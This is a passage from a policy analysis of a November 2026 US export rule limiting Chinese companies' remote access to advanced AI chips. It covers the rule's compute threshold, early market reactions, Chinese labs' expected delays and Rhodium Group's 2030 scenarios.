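IFP put the capability lag at about 6.5 months when it published the sixteenfold ratio. In the simple lag model, a sixteenfold gap should produce a lag of 10 to 19 months. IFP named distillation as one of the main reasons Chinese models were closer than would be expected from their compute.

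### What the November rule requires

BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text, according to BIS (2026). In BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the stated aim is to prevent companies from China and other "countries of concern" from using American chips abroad to train or run advanced models. (The text calls AI "super intelligence", following an executive order, but it concerns the same kinds of chips as the earlier rules.)

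The main requirements are these:

- An exporter needs a licence to supply advanced AI chips if it knows that a data center will use them to provide a "significant" amount of computing power to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.
- The same applies to chips that are already abroad. If a data center starts serving such a company on this scale, its owner or operator needs a licence.
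- Data centers that already did so before the rule have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face future export restrictions.
- The licence requirement doesn't apply to commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products or videos for users.
- Most chip sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whoever the customer is, because BIS considers the risk of diversion high there. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

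The rule also makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced foreign factories, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule. BIS warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or stricter chip licensing.

A "significant" amount means more than 12 million points of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This limit applies to a single data center or to a group that shares work over a network. An H100 scores 15,832 and a B200 about 36,000, so the limit is equivalent to about 758 H100s or 333 B200s.

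A Chinese company could still train R1 within that limit, since DeepSeek used only 512 H800s. V3's cluster of 2,048 H800s would be 2.7 times the limit. At the speed DeepSeek got from its H800s, 758 H100s would need almost five months for V3's pretraining, 14 months for V4-Pro's and more than 12 years for a run of 10^26 FLOP. The rule therefore does little to stop a lab from building a model like DeepSeek's early ones, but it rules out the largest training runs on unlicensed rented chips.

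A fixed limit will weaken as methods become more efficient. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, then a year later a lab could match V4-Pro in about two and a half months on the same 758 chips. But American labs will also have advanced by then.

BIS will consider each licence application above the limit individually, so the rule isn't a complete ban even there. Its strictness depends on how many licences BIS grants, which nobody outside the government could know in the first weeks. Companies also had reason to be more cautious than the rule requires. Morrison Foerster considers some of what BIS wrote about the legality of past rentals "contestable", and Nvidia warned its customers that they could face lawsuits for serving Chinese clients (Morales, 2026, *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule*).

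### The first effects

Data centers and their suppliers reacted within days. Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that at least two of Nvidia's server partners had suspended deliveries to customers in Southeast Asia. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data center that was to serve ByteDance. According to AIAIAI.FYI (2026), SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled by early December.

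Rental prices fell, as one would expect if Chinese customers were leaving the market. An hour on a B300, a newer Blackwell chip, cost $7.72 at the end of October and later $7.19, a 7 percent drop, according to an index cited by The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). At the lower price, $12.58 billion would rent about 200,000 B300s for a year. But prices may have fallen for other reasons too, and some of the cancelled business may have covered several years.

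The effects on Chinese models were still mostly forecasts.

| Company | Observed by late November | Expected | Source of the expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | Had not released GLM-5.5, planned for November | Release in early 2027 or later | Unnamed person |
| Moonshot | No reported delay | Twelve months or more between major models instead of six, if it loses all overseas compute | Unnamed people |
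| Tencent | No reported delay | Longer development of a future Hunyuan model | Its president, Martin Lau |
| Alibaba | No reported cut | Possibly a smaller expansion of its data centers | Its chief executive, Eddie Wu |

Z.ai's GLM-5.5 is the only model observed to have been delayed, and the chip rule is very unlikely to have caused the delay. The company had planned to release the model in November, the rule took effect on the 19th, and data centers could keep serving existing Chinese customers until February. One of The Business Times' sources said the model was late partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. The same source thought the new rule could further delay the release, from the end of 2026 to the first quarter of 2027 or later, but that had not happened yet.

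Z.ai also showed how efficiency can reduce the impact of a delay. On 23 November it released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. GLM-5.5 was planned to have about three trillion.

In its forecast, Moonshot assumes that it loses all its overseas computing power, which is the worst case because the rule allows licences. If each new model still trailed the American leaders by two months at release, a six-month release interval would let Moonshot's lag grow from two months to eight before the next release, with an average of five. With a twelve-month interval, the lag would grow to 14 months and average eight. Doubling the interval would therefore add three months to Moonshot's average lag. China's overall lag would grow by less if other labs released good models in between.

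Tencent and Alibaba gave their warnings on the record, so the warnings are easier to check later. Lau told investors on a call that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Executives may have wanted to prepare shareholders for disappointing results, but they had little reason to make their own companies sound weaker than they were. Neither company put a number on the effect.

The crackdown on distillation and the chip rule came so close together that their effects will be hard to tell apart. Delays before February 2027 are more likely to come from the crackdown, except at labs whose suppliers dropped them early. After that, comparing companies would help. Ho expects Moonshot and MiniMax to suffer most because they own little hardware and might have to rent from their Chinese rivals, while Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba have data centers at home. Chips are the likelier cause if Moonshot slows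 down much more than Alibaba, but distillation probably mattered more if labs with plenty of chips slow down just as much.

The effect could also take time to appear. Chinese companies were scrambling for overseas capacity in early November, before BIS released the rule. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis thinks labs may adapt by training in China and running inference abroad. That would reverse the usual division, in which they trained on rented Blackwells and used Chinese chips mainly for inference. They would also have to train on the Chinese hardware that caused DeepSeek so much trouble in 2025.

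### Rhodium Group's scenarios for 2030

In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, the research firm Rhodium Group compared two paths for US policy. On the looser path, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips, but only through large American cloud companies. On the stricter path, it enforces the limits on renting, stops smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. For each path, the firm considered both weak and strong growth in China's own chip production.

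The last column of the table shows the 2030 gap as a capability lag, calculated with the simple lag model. The lower figure is for effective compute growing 24-fold a year, and the higher one is for sixfold growth.

| US policy | Chinese chip production | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030 | Lag in 2030 (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser | Weak growth | 7 | 5 | 6 to 11 |
| Looser | Strong growth | 7 | 3 | 4 to 7 |
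| Stricter | Weak growth | 12 | 17 | 11 to 19 |
| Stricter | Strong growth | 12 | 5 | 6 to 11 |

The model has predicted longer lags than Chinese labs have had, so the differences between the rows are more useful than the figures themselves. Rhodium Group estimates that strict enforcement would raise the 2027 gap from sixfold to twelvefold. That doubling would add 2.6 to 4.6 months to the lag.

The looser path begins with a sevenfold gap, slightly wider than the sixfold gap without strict enforcement. This is probably because Rhodium Group thinks Washington has to end smuggling and unregulated renting on either path. Otherwise Chinese companies would have little reason to accept an American cloud company's terms.

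By 2030, growth in China's chip production matters about as much as US policy. On the stricter path, Chinese companies have few American chips left, so almost all their new computing power has to come from domestic production. Strong rather than weak growth in that production then cuts the gap by a factor of 3.4. On the looser path, it cuts the gap by a factor of only 1.7, because rented American chips make up more of the total.

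Rhodium Group thinks Washington will most likely follow a muddled course between the two paths, because fear of Chinese retaliation and shifts in who has influence in the White House could keep it from committing to either. US policy since R1 supports that expectation.

### Do stricter rules speed up Chinese chipmaking?

Huang and others in the technology industry argue that tighter controls push China towards self-reliance, and that the United States would have more influence if Chinese companies kept depending on its chips. Nvidia would profit from such a policy, but some evidence supports the argument. Wang estimates that Nvidia had 55 percent of China's AI chip market in 2025. If it leaves, Chinese chipmakers gain those customers and the money to improve their products. Kok and colleagues report that companies which had treated Chinese chips as a backup now see them as a priority. Huawei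 has also moved up the launch of its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to early 2027.

People who want strict controls reply that supply was always a bigger obstacle than demand. Huawei's suppliers can't make enough processors or memory, and more orders won't quickly change that. Huawei's chipmaker, SMIC, was already running at 98 percent of capacity in November, and buyers such as DeepSeek faced waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to Ho. IFP estimated that Huawei would produce only 1 to 2 percent as much AI computing power in 2026 as the United States. Using satellite images, Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimate that one of China's largest AI data centers has about 7 percent of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the United States, and expect it to stay far behind until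 at least 2028.

Beijing's behaviour also weakens Huang's argument. Beijing withheld approval for the 600,000 H200s before the November rule existed, when Washington was willing to sell them. China was pursuing self-reliance even while controls were loose, so loosening them again might not restore much dependence.

By Rhodium Group's figures, the effect of strict rules on the gap in 2030 depends on how much they spur Chinese production. If production would be strong under strict rules but weak under looser ones, the gap is fivefold either way, and Washington has given up sales for a lead that lasts only a few years. If production grows at the same rate whatever Washington does, strict rules leave the gap 1.7 to 3.4 times as wide as looser ones would. The actual effect could easily be in between, because better funding helps a chipmaker even when it can't buy the best machines.

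A temporary lead might still be worth having. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese labs, expects AI to begin building its own successors soon and thinks the country ahead at that point could gain a lasting advantage. On that view, a twelvefold gap in 2027 matters more than a fivefold one in 2030. Huang expects such self-improvement to be a normal step in AI's development, which would make the later years matter as much as the next one.
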